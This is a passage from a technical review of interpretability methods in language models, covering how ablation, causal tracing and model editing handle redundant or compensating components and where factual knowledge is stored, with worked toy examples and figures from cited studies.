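Noising can recover all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but not all those of OR gates, while denoising can recover all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates but not all those of AND gates. Noising fails on the OR model, for example, when a search removes components one at a time and leaves out any whose loss doesn't change the output. Ablating head 1 changes nothing, so the search leaves it out. Ablating head 2 as well drops the output from 1 to 0, so the search keeps head 2. If the search had started with head 2, it would have kept head 1 instead. Two researchers could therefore each find a single location for the same function and disagree about where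 it is.

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated, and complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. The second corollary is that the smallest faithful circuit contains every input of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit contains every input of the OR and ADDER gates but only one input of each AND gate. So a small circuit that reproduces a behaviour is not evidence that the model has no other way of producing it.

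Chen and colleagues also looked for these gates in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They classed a connection as OR if denoising found it but noising did not. The OR connections almost always joined components with the same function to a shared target, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The AND connections mostly joined components with different functions. We would expect this pattern if OR connections reflect redundancy.

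Their evidence that redundancy makes searches unstable is weaker. They ran one search method repeatedly with different random seeds, looking for circuits of 1,000 connections. Pairs of circuits found with noising alone differed by about 90 more connections than pairs found with noising and denoising combined. But the combined version averaged the results of two searches, which would probably reduce random variation anyway. The proportion of OR connections also depended heavily on the search method, so the results don't give an estimate of how much of the model is redundant.

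### Interaction effects

Few real components fit any of these gates exactly. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measure how far a component departs from simple addition. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted one and $M$ the component. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output on the clean prompt when the component has its value from the corrupted prompt, and $Y(a', M(a))$ is the reverse. Then

$$\text{ablation effect} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

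$$\text{restoration effect} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

$$\text{INT} = \text{ablation effect} - \text{restoration effect}$$

INT is the interaction between the component and the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the first quantity the natural indirect effect and the second the pure indirect effect, which corresponds to what Meng and colleagues call the indirect effect. In the toy models, INT is −1 for each OR input, +1 for each AND input and 0 for each ADDER input.

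The most striking case is name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small. On IOI prompts, its ablation effect is 0.294, about a ninth of its restoration effect of 2.575. Its interaction is the difference between the two, 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281.

Causal tracing can miss the heads that detect the repeated name, which ablation finds. Nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank between 2nd and 26th by ablation effect, but between 19th and 139th by restoration effect. The corrupted prompts in this experiment contain three unrelated names, so there is no repeated name to detect, and restoring one head has little effect while the others in the chain are still corrupted.

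A negative interaction is not enough to determine why a component matters less in the intact model. Another component could supply the same information in parallel, act as a backup or suppress it. For example, the three backup heads that matter about as much without the name movers as with them also have negative interactions.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved a bound on the size of the interaction:

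$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, C$$

Here $\delta_M$ is how far the corruption moves the component's output, $\delta_B$ is how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and $C$ is the greatest curvature of the later computation between the runs. If the later computation is linear over this range, the interaction is zero, and ablation and restoration give the same result.

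In GPT-2 small, ablation and restoration agreed less as the distance between the two prompts grew. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two methods ranked the heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). On the IOI task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corruption swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it replaced all the names. In GPT-2 medium, replacing all the names gave a correlation of 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not test factual recall, but the noise used in causal tracing moves the subject's vectors a long way, so the two methods are likely to disagree there too.

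A group of components can even change from helping to hurting when other components are ablated. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the margin when the circuit is intact but reduce it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, so no single number describes their contribution.

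### Overdetermined and pre-empted causes

In Mueller's terms, restoration finds both causes in a case of overdetermination, but only the active one in a case of pre-emption.

The table below shows restoration applied to the toy models from earlier. A main component copies an input of 2, and the corruption sets that input to 0. In the parallel case, both components feed a third one that adds 2 to the output if either is active.

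| Relation to the other component | Ablate main | Ablate other | Restore main | Restore other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel supplier | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Backup that switches on | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Compensation in proportion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eraser | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 |

Restoring a component sets it to its value in the clean run. An idle backup has a value of zero in that run, so restoring it does nothing, and neither ablation nor restoration shows that it could have supplied the answer. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would find the main component in a case of pre-emption. This is true only if the backup doesn't fully compensate for the loss of the main component, which Heimersheim and Nanda argue is usually the case.

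Causal tracing misses most of what head 10.2, a backup head in GPT-2 small, can contribute. Restoring the head has an effect of about 0.12, but ablating it after the name movers are removed lowers performance by 0.31. The restoration effect is smaller because it measures only what the head does in the intact model.

Proportional compensation is harder to detect because the other component adds whatever is missing and subtracts any surplus. When restoration returns the main component to 2 while the input is still 0, the other component subtracts 2 and the output does not change. Like ablation, tracing leaves later components free to respond, so compensation can affect it too. Tracing has an advantage over ablation only if the compensation is non-linear or the corruption disables it.

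Corrupting the prompt may well disable some of the compensation for head 9.9. Part of that compensation is copy suppression by head 10.7, which requires the name to appear earlier in the text. When researchers restore the output of 9.9 in a prompt that has three other names and no "Mary", 10.7 cannot suppress "Mary" in the usual way. The restoration effect of 2.575 therefore probably overstates what 9.9 contributes in the intact model. For comparison, Gong and colleagues report a direct contribution of 2.52 for all three name movers together, though on a different set of IOI prompts.

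Mueller adds that missing redundant causes is a systematic error. If a model encodes some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation will miss more of the causes behind those kinds. For example, if a model had more routes to well-known facts than to obscure ones, ablation would make components look less important for the well-known facts, even if they contributed equally to both.

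### The choice of corruption

The toy models are built on the assumption that the corruption disables both inputs completely. If it only halves them, the OR model still outputs 1, so there is nothing to restore and tracing finds neither head. The AND model outputs 0, and restoring one head raises the output to 0.5. Each head would then appear to contribute half, as if their effects simply added up.

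Noise on the subject does not remove all information about the answer. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL still gave the right token a probability of 8.47% under noise, nearly a third of its original probability. Some of the remaining probability may come from the rest of the prompt, which narrows the kind of answer that fits.

Strong noise has a different drawback. It gives the model inputs unlike any it saw in training. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares adding noise with swapping the subject for another, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. The experiment used 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and restored the outputs of neighbouring MLP layers at the last subject token. The peak effect was two to five times higher with noise. Restoring five layers at a time gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely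 visible with swapped subjects.

Part of the difference between noise and replacement may come from what each corruption removes. Replacing one landmark with another preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, so restoration only has to supply what distinguishes the two. Noise removes both the category and the distinguishing details. The paper does not conclude that the peak under noise is an artifact. Replacement sometimes gives the sharper peak, as in GPT-J on addition and subtraction, where replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as concentrated as noise did.

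There is also some direct evidence that noise disrupts later components. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the right name. With noise on the repeated name, they split their attention between the two names, 26% and 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered about half of the lost margin (0.49), compared with all of it (1.04) when the researchers had replaced the name instead of adding noise. Here noise made important heads look less important, the opposite of its effect on the MLP layers.

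The result also depends on the metric. In the factual experiment with noise, restoring MLP layers at the last subject token had 1.74 times as much total effect on the answer's probability as restoring them at the middle subject tokens. When the effect was measured by the difference between two logits, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect. Replacing the subject instead of adding noise gave ratios of 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. Recall therefore appears concentrated at the last subject token partly because the effect is measured by probability.

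### Restoring a window of layers

*Towards Best Practices* tested how much Meng and colleagues' ten-layer windows matter by comparing the effect of restoring a whole window with the sum of the effects of restoring each of its layers alone. With noise corruption, the peak effect for windows of three, five and ten layers was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the sums. If the ten-layer ratio also held for Meng and colleagues' prompts, the effects of restoring each layer alone would add up to only about 4.1 percentage points at their peak of 6.6, or roughly 0.4 per layer.

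The paper suggests two explanations. One is that restoring a whole window prevents corrupted outputs from entering between the restored layers. The other is that the layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone, as in an AND gate. Either way, the effect belongs to the whole window, so plotting it at the central layer makes recall look more concentrated than it is.

A third possible cause is that effects are measured in probabilities. Suppose the right answer has one rival and corruption leaves it 6 logits behind. Restoring either of two layers adds 4 logits and raises the answer's probability from 0.2% to 11.9%. Restoring both adds 8 logits and raises it to 88.1%. The joint effect on probability is nearly four times the sum of the separate effects, even though the layers' effects on the logits are additive. This cannot be the whole explanation, because restoring a window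 of layers generally had an effect at least 20% larger than the sum of the single-layer effects across the measures tested, including logit differences.

Averaging over prompts has the opposite effect, because it can make recall look more spread out than it is for any one fact. The peak of Meng and colleagues' average map recovers about a third of the gap. When they instead picked the best window for each prompt, the average probability was 23.6%, which recovers about 82% of the gap. Choosing the best of many windows inflates this figure, but part of the difference is probably because the most effective place varies from fact to fact.

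### Models that repair corrupted inputs

Tracing also assumes that the model cannot recover from the corruption. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, show that models often do. They trained small transformers to continue arithmetic sequences, using only clean ones, then tested them on sequences with some of the numbers corrupted. The larger model still gave the right continuation half the time when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters also correctly answered some questions that had deleted, replaced or misspelled words, or irrelevant sentences mixed in.

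If a model recovers a fact despite the corruption, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is small, so tracing has little to restore. Including such prompts lowers the average effect. Excluding them may be worse, because it could remove the facts that the model can retrieve in several ways.

Garg and Beck also restored clean states at different positions and layers. In the first layer of the larger arithmetic model, restoring a corrupted position changed the answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all the effect was at the final position. The effect shifted similarly in the language models, at depths that varied with the task.

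Meng and colleagues' map of factual recall has the same broad outline, with an early site at the corrupted subject and a late site at the end of the prompt. But the arithmetic models have no MLP layers and recall no facts about named subjects, so one would expect an early and a late site whenever information has to travel from a corrupted position to the final one. The large contribution of MLP layers at the subject is more specific evidence about factual recall.

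Garg and Beck learned little from ablation about where the arithmetic model repairs its inputs. They made four, six or all eight heads in one layer attend uniformly to all earlier positions, and accuracy on corrupted sequences stayed close to normal. Other layers may have compensated, or the information may already have been in the residual stream. They also averaged the results over layers, which could hide a large effect from one layer.

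These experiments are only indirectly relevant to causal tracing. Garg and Beck did not add noise to the subject of a factual prompt, and in the language-model tests they left the answer choices or the answer's text intact. They describe recovery from a corrupted input as related to, but distinct from, self-repair after an internal ablation. It is unknown how much of the 8.47% that remained in Meng and colleagues' corrupted runs came from this kind of repair.

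### When each method understates how widely a model distributes a fact

Suppose ten MLP layers could take part in recalling a fact. The table gives the effect of ablating or restoring one of them, as a share of the full effect.

| How the layers combine | Ablate one | Restore one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 0% | 100% |
| One works and nine are idle backups | 0% | 100% for the working layer, 0% for the others |
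| Each adds a tenth | 10% | 10% |
| The answer requires all ten | 100% | 0% |

Ablation understates how widely the model distributes the fact when any one layer is enough to produce the answer, or when idle layers can take over for a removed one, because no layer then appears to matter. When the answer requires all ten layers, ablation does not understate the distribution and may overstate it, since removing a layer that only passes information on has the same effect as removing one that stores it.

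Causal tracing understates how widely a fact is distributed across layers when the answer requires several layers together, when the layers that could supply it instead are inactive in the clean run, and when the model recovers from the corruption without restored activations. If the layers' contributions simply add up, both ablation and tracing measure them correctly. But if ten layers each have an effect below 20%, a researcher who ignores effects that small would miss all ten.

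Tracing overstates how widely a fact is distributed when the fact is stored in one layer but passes through a series of states. Restoring any one of those states may bring the answer back, so the map shows many effective places. Restoring a wide window of layers can cause the opposite error, because it can make a weak effect spread over many layers look like one strong peak.

Restoring single MLP layers in GPT-2 XL had a negligible effect. If several layers had each held a complete and active copy of a fact, restoring one should have brought back much of the answer, unless the corrupted outputs of the other layers interfered. The result fits better with layers that each add a little or that depend on one another. In that case, restoring one layer at a time would make it seem that no layer holds the fact, and ablating one at a time could do the same if the contributions were small.

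## Whether compensation shows that a fact is stored in several places

Researchers sometimes treat compensation as a sign that a model holds its facts redundantly. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, for instance, take the Hydra effect to imply that a model can retrieve a fact through several pathways. Going from there to the claim that the model stores the fact in several places takes a longer argument:

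1. The model still gives the right answer after a researcher ablates a component.
2. It does so because other components supply the answer.
3. Those components supply it from their own store, meaning that their own weights link the subject to the attribute.
4. The model therefore stores the fact in several places.

The first premise is usually only partly true. In McGrath and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, later layers restored at most about 70% of the lost logit. Counting only right answers can hide the remaining loss.

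The second premise holds in some cases, such as when attention layer 20 contributed more after layer 18 was removed. It fails where normalisation or weaker erasure compensated for the loss, since neither supplies the answer. The third premise is the weakest, because typical ablation experiments don't test it.

### Two readers of one store

Two hypothetical models complete the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". In both, early MLP layers write "Seattle" at the last subject token, and head A carries it to the end of the prompt. Both also have a later component that takes over if head A contributes nothing. In the first model, this is head B, which also reads "Seattle" from the subject token. In the second, it is a late MLP layer whose own weights link the Space Needle to Seattle, so it needs only the subject's name.

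| What the researcher ablates | One store, two readers | Two stores |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | Right answer | Right answer |
| The later component | Right answer | Right answer |
| Head A and the later component | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| The early MLP layers at the subject | Wrong answer | Right answer |

Only the last intervention tells the two models apart. McGrath and colleagues ablated layers at the final token, so their results fit either one.

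Geva and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the case in the last row. In GPT-2 XL, they replaced the subject's state that the attention layers read with earlier versions, saved before the MLP layers had added most of the attributes. The rate at which attention extracted the answer fell by up to 50%. Extraction therefore depends heavily on what the MLP layers add, but some still happens without it.

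Part of that remainder may come from the attention heads. In GPT-2 XL, about 150 heads had weights that linked a subject to its attribute. Most were in layers 24 to 45, and the most frequently used ones held hundreds of such links. Another part may come from the subject's token vectors, which carry some information before any layer has run, such as the hint of Italy in the name "Pietro Mennea".

### Associations in late weights

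The most direct test of the third premise transfers weights between models instead of activations. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) trained models on new facts, mostly about which actors appeared together in invented films. They then ran the original model, switching to the newly trained weights at chosen token positions. If the new weights are needed only while the model processes the actor's name, the model must have added the fact at that point. If they are needed only at the last token, the model can retrieve the fact there from a subject representation that never contained it.

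Both routes exist. Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and the last token recovered nearly all of the fully trained model's accuracy. Using them everywhere else gave accuracy near zero. In some models and sentence forms, one of the two places was enough on its own.

Nief and colleagues also looked for the weights responsible for retrieval at the last token by comparing a model that had learned the relevant facts with one that had learned only the form of the task. In Gemma and Llama, most of the difference came from the feed-forward (MLP) weights and the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers. These late weights hold information about particular actors, so a component that appears to read out facts can also store them.

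This is good evidence that the third premise is sometimes true, but it has limits. A layer uses the same weights at every position, so success at two positions does not by itself show that there are two sets of weights, and Nief and colleagues did not trace the route through the actor's name to particular layers. They also counted an answer as right if it was among the model's top five tokens. The facts had been added recently, through many rephrasings of the same few templates, and a model may store facts from its original training differently. When Gemma learned from twenty Wikipedia articles instead, the two places together still recovered nearly everything, but each alone was weaker.

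### Answers that add up from different evidence

A component can also support the right answer without storing the fact at all. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They split each head's direct effect according to which earlier tokens it came from, and found four kinds of contribution at the final position:

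- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise its attributes, such as "Italy" and "Rome". They often do so whatever the question is. One such head still raises "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.
- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise many countries, with no preference for the right one.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers at the final token also raise many countries, again without favouring the right one.

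The model predicts "Italy" because it is the only token that both kinds of evidence support. Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive when several components each raise the correct logit, their outputs differ in kind, and their sum favours the correct answer even if some of them alone would not. They explicitly exclude two identical components that only add confidence.

Their toy model decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 12 and −0.5 for 4 or 9. No part of this model stores the answer for 12, and neither circuit is a backup for the other.

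Additive recall can make a fact look redundant when it is not. Suppose two subject heads each add 1.5 to "Italy" and "Rome", while relation heads add 3 to "Italy" and "Spain".

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| One subject head ablated | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Both subject heads ablated | 3 | 0 | 3 |

After the first ablation, the model still answers "Italy", although no component has changed its output and self-repair is zero. After the second, the relation heads still give "Italy" half of its original logit, but they give "Spain" the same amount. The difference between the two logits has fallen from 3 to 0, which shows that nothing specific to the Colosseum is left. A researcher who measures only the logit of "Italy" might wrongly conclude that half of the fact survives elsewhere.

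The additive account does not rule out late stores. Chughtai and colleagues relied mostly on direct effects and used a small, hand-written set of prompts. Their finding that late MLP layers do not favour the right attribute comes mainly from Pythia, one of the two models in which Nief and colleagues found weak retrieval at the last token, so it may not hold for Gemma and Llama.

### Alternative paths at the subject's tokens

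Hochman and colleagues looked for redundancy at the position where the model enriches the subject. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly with a single token. They used two operations to test which layers have to process the subject before the model can answer.

The lock operation stops further processing of the subject by copying the state of each subject token at one layer into all higher layers at the same position. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the model answers "German" only if the subject is locked at a late enough layer. The earliest layer that works is where the model no longer needs to process the subject.

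The isolate operation tests whether a chosen set of layers is enough to produce the answer. The first chosen layer receives the subject's token vectors directly, and each later one receives the output of the chosen layer before it. At the layers in between, the researchers insert states from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still gives the original subject's answer, "German", it did not need the skipped layers.

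The search for a path then works step by step:

1. Starting from the subject's token vectors, jump to the highest layer that still leads to the right answer.
2. From that layer's output, jump as far as possible again.
3. Stop when locking the latest output gives the right answer.

The search for the primary path could not go beyond the layer that the lock operation had identified, while the search for an alternative path could continue to the end of the model.

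| | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts with a different alternative path | – | 80.1% | – | 82.7% |
| Mean length, counting the token vectors as a step | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Mean final layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Mean number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

Hochman and colleagues conclude that no single layer is responsible for a fact, since most paths need several layers. They also emphasise that the paths are not continuous. This is more true of Qwen, where 78.6% of primary paths skipped at least one layer, than of Llama, where only 33.1% did. The other two thirds of Llama's primary paths ran through every layer until they ended.

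The researchers also joined the start of a primary path to the end of an alternative one. For 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen, at least one such hybrid gave the right answer. Layers in the two paths therefore do not always correspond one to one, and one layer can sometimes do the work of several.

The attribute is not always complete at the subject's tokens by the end of a path. When Hochman and colleagues replaced the subject's state after the end of the path, the model failed in over 94% of cases, so that state was necessary. But when they kept only that final state and made everything before it counterfactual, the model failed for 44.5% of primary paths in Llama and about 77% of alternative ones. Later tokens evidently also used the subject's earlier states. About 15% of paths required correct information to leave the subject's tokens at the first layer, which the researchers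 did not expect. Some of the retrieval may therefore happen at other positions.

### Whether another path is another store

Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether an intact model uses the deeper paths. These paths may be "degenerate remnants of the training process" that work only when the model is forced to use them. The isolate operation puts the model in unusual states, for example by feeding raw token vectors to a layer that normally receives the output of many earlier layers.

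The depth of the alternative paths also depends partly on the search, which always takes the longest jump available. When the researchers repeated the search without the counterfactual states, path lengths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended later on average, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama and at layer 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. They suggest that conflicting information about another person forces the model to compute the attribute earlier. The number of steps therefore seems more stable than their location.

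Even if intact models do use these paths, paths with different layers may still draw on the same stored copy of a fact. According to Hochman and colleagues, a layer on a path may extract part of the attribute from the weights, prepare the subject's state for extraction, or convert an extracted value into a usable form. Two paths could therefore share the layer that holds the association and differ only in the layers that handle preparation or conversion. The 80.1% and 82.7% figures include any path that differs from the primary one by even a single layer.

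The alternative paths use deeper layers on average, which makes some separate storage plausible. To demonstrate it for a particular fact, a researcher would need to find two paths with no layers in common, or disable the shared layers and show that the model can still retrieve the fact.

The search could also have underestimated redundancy. It tried only two upper limits and never undid a jump, so it would have missed many valid combinations. The results give a lower bound on the number of paths, but not on the number of places where the fact is stored.

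Similar reasoning applies to an older, stronger claim. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes separate sets of neurons that store the same fact, at least one of which must be active for the model to get the fact right. Two stores would behave this way, but so would two sets of neurons that process the output of a single earlier store.

### The mismatch between tracing and editing

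If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. Their main editing method was ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing. ROME changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to the second weight matrix of one MLP layer.

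For each fact, they traced every layer and edited the model at nine different layers. They measured the success of an edit as the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

where $o_{\text{false}}$ is the new, false answer. If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" as the location of the Space Needle from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

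The tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work. At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but editing layer 6 still changed them.

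ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects edits failing at the last layer.

The result extends beyond ROME. Hase and colleagues tried three other editing procedures, including fine-tuning only one layer or five adjacent layers, and four other goals: restoring the model's answer under noise, erasing the fact, strengthening it, and forcing the right answer when the subject is noisy. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more, although much of the variance remained. It helped most consistently in the noisy-subject task, which imitates causal tracing most closely.

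### Explanations of the mismatch

Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store a given fact, and that some of them happen to do so. An edit at one layer could then override what other layers contribute. This proposal concerns where a fact could be stored and does not imply that the original fact is in several layers. They also suggest that tracing finds where the model's states carry the information, while editing finds where an intervention best changes the output.

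*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) later supported that separation. Wang and Veitch tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple editing method, heads chosen for their association with truthfulness worked much better than random ones. Once the researchers optimised the edits, random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five where editing that head alone was as effective as training the output matrices of every layer. Truthfulness is not a stored fact, but the same reasoning applies to facts. A successful edit at a location is little evidence that the location originally held what the edit changed.

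Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that methods which score components by their effect on the output tend to select those that extract an attribute, because many facts share these components and they are easy to detect. The MLP layers that look the attribute up are more spread out and affect the output only indirectly. An edit to the extraction components can therefore change the answer without changing the stored fact.

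Hochman and colleagues suggest instead that an edit works by intervening at a step the subject's representation has to pass through, wherever the fact may be. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) studies how to remove information about people from models that process images and text. It similarly separates causal involvement from editable storage, and it tests the weights as well as the activations.

Some of the mismatch may be noise in tracing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such methods, used three wordings to trace the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location. The peak was at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording. If a fact's apparent location in the model shifts this much with wording, it is unlikely to predict the best layer for an edit.

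Tracing effects and editing success can still follow similar patterns across layers when averaged over many facts. Park and Jo compared these patterns in two diffusion language models. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in layers beyond those identified by tracing. Hase and colleagues' near-zero correlations are for individual facts at a fixed layer, so they do not conflict with the high correlation in LLaDA.

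### Facts that survive an edit

Recent work finds that the original fact often persists after a successful edit, which might not be expected if the model stored it only in the edited place. Holmov and colleagues edited facts in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B using ROME and MEMIT, a related method that spreads an edit over several layers. They then searched for a single fixed set of weights in the edited layer, called a mask, that would undo many different edits when set to zero.

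The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights. On facts not used to find the mask, the model again preferred the original answer to the edited one in 68% to 82% of cases. The mask was the same for every fact, so it could not have contained the answers. Applying the mask during editing lowered ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%.

Holmov and colleagues argue that these edits suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer's logit as it normally did to the original answer's. Attention in later layers carried this signal forward, while the later MLP layers behaved much as before. This would explain how an edit to one layer can succeed even if a fact has several routes to the answer, because the new signal outweighs what those routes contribute.

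ROME adds a matrix to a layer's existing weights, so the old weights are still part of the sum. Zeroing the entries that matter most to the addition could let that layer's old weights produce the original answer again, so the answer's return does not show that the fact survived in another layer. A better test of storage elsewhere would be to remove the edited layer's output completely and check whether the original answer comes back.

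Other evidence that facts persist has the same problem. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) recovered most edited facts by changing only the input, across three models and five editing methods. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that after twenty later rounds of learning, facts the model now answered wrongly were still detectable in the probabilities it assigned. In both cases the model retains the fact in some form, but its location is unknown.

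Guo and colleagues edited a model to change which sports it associated with certain athletes, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the sport from the model's internal states. After edits guided by tracing, probes on the early layers still identified the original sport with almost 100% accuracy. After edits to the lookup MLP layers, they identified it much less often. The old fact seems to have survived the tracing-guided edits because they missed the main place where it was stored, so a second copy is not needed to explain the result.

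Removing an edit does not always restore the original fact. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes a case where an edit had changed a model's answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia". Further training removed "Philadelphia", but the model then answered "London". This is a single example, and the further training may also have disturbed the original fact.

### The case for localised storage

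Someone who thinks that facts are localised can accept most of this. They can still claim that a limited group of MLP layers, not necessarily a single layer, does most of the storing, and that much of the apparent redundancy is in how the model reads facts out.

Incomplete repair supports this view. If a model had a full second copy of each fact that could take over, ablation should do almost no lasting damage, but a substantial part of the loss usually remains. When Geva and colleagues zeroed ten early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, later layers did not restore most of the lost attributes at the subject's position. However, a block of ten layers could contain several places where a fact is stored, and a partial copy elsewhere would also produce incomplete repair.

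A second argument is that a few components often account for most of an effect. In Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false task, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selected individual neurons for each edit and reported more successful edits, with fewer side effects on other facts, than methods that choose a layer by causal tracing. However, a component can be important because many facts pass through it. Two neurons that affect the verdict on hundreds of unrelated statements are unlikely to store all those facts.

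Edits succeed at almost any layer, so success at a single layer is limited evidence of where a fact is stored. How well edits hold at different locations is more informative. Guo and colleagues edited facts about athletes' sports in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, changing the same number of parameters at each of several locations. Only edits to the lookup MLP layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions about the athletes, where they beat the alternatives by more than 40 percentage points. They then retrained each model on the true sports of half of the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited at the locations chosen by tracing recovered up to 63% of the seemingly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for those edited at the lookup layers.

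*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) adds that the MLP circuits behind factual tasks tend to stay in place during further training, and gives this as a reason why targeting them works better than targeting random components. We would expect neither result if every part of the network could store a fact equally well.

Both results concern groups of MLP layers, so they are compatible with Hochman and colleagues' finding that a fact needs several layers. They are harder to reconcile with the fact having complete, independent copies outside the group, because such copies should have let the old facts return. However, the relearning result comes only from tests on athletes and three sports. On CounterFact, the models relearned almost nothing wherever the edit was made, so the test could not distinguish one location from another.

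## Whether compensation grows with model size

In the most careful measurement so far, Gupta and colleagues found that larger models restore a smaller share of a comparable loss after an ablation. One might expect the opposite, because larger models have more components that could take over. In that case, ablation would be most misleading in the largest models. But Gupta and colleagues studied the task of copying a name, and results differ on other tasks, partly because the studies measure different things.

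### Four meanings of "more redundancy"

The claim that larger models are more redundant could refer to any of these quantities:

- the share of a loss that later components restore
- the number of components that respond to an ablation
- the number of layers whose removal is harmful on its own (fewer would mean more redundancy)
- the number of alternative paths that are each sufficient for the answer

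In a larger model, more heads can respond to an ablation while restoring less of the lost effect. Suppose an ablation removes 1 logit of direct effect in each of two models. In the small model, a single head responds and adds 0.9. In the large one, twelve heads add 0.1 each and eight subtract 0.1 each, for a net gain of 0.4. Twenty times as many heads respond in the large model, but they restore 40% of the loss instead of 90%.

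The number of layers whose removal is harmful can fall as models grow, even without compensation. Suppose 8 layers in a small model each add 0.5 logits to the right answer's lead, and 32 layers in a larger model each add 0.125. If the other layers don't compensate, removing one layer lowers the lead by 0.5 in the small model and 0.125 in the larger one. A study that counts only losses above 0.3 as harmful would therefore report eight such layers in the small model and none in the larger one.

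Paths are hard to compare for a similar reason. A 16-layer model has about 65,000 subsets of layers, while a 32-layer model has about 4.3 billion. Even if the same fraction of subsets worked in both, the deeper model would have far more working subsets. Hochman and colleagues looked for one alternative path per fact in two models of about 8 billion parameters, so their results can't show a trend with size.

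### Why the damage has to match

Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten most important retrieval heads in each of six Pythia models. Repair fell from about 80% of the lost direct effect in the smallest model to about 29% in the largest. Some of that fall could be due to unequal damage, because ablating ten heads removed between about 1.3 and 3.7 logits of direct effect, depending on the model.

Unequal damage matters because some kinds of compensation are limited. If a head normally subtracts 0.4 from the answer's logit, it can restore at most 0.4 by stopping. That is 80% of a 0.5-logit loss but 20% of a 2-logit loss. Two identical models would therefore seem to differ in their capacity for repair if ablation damaged one more than the other.

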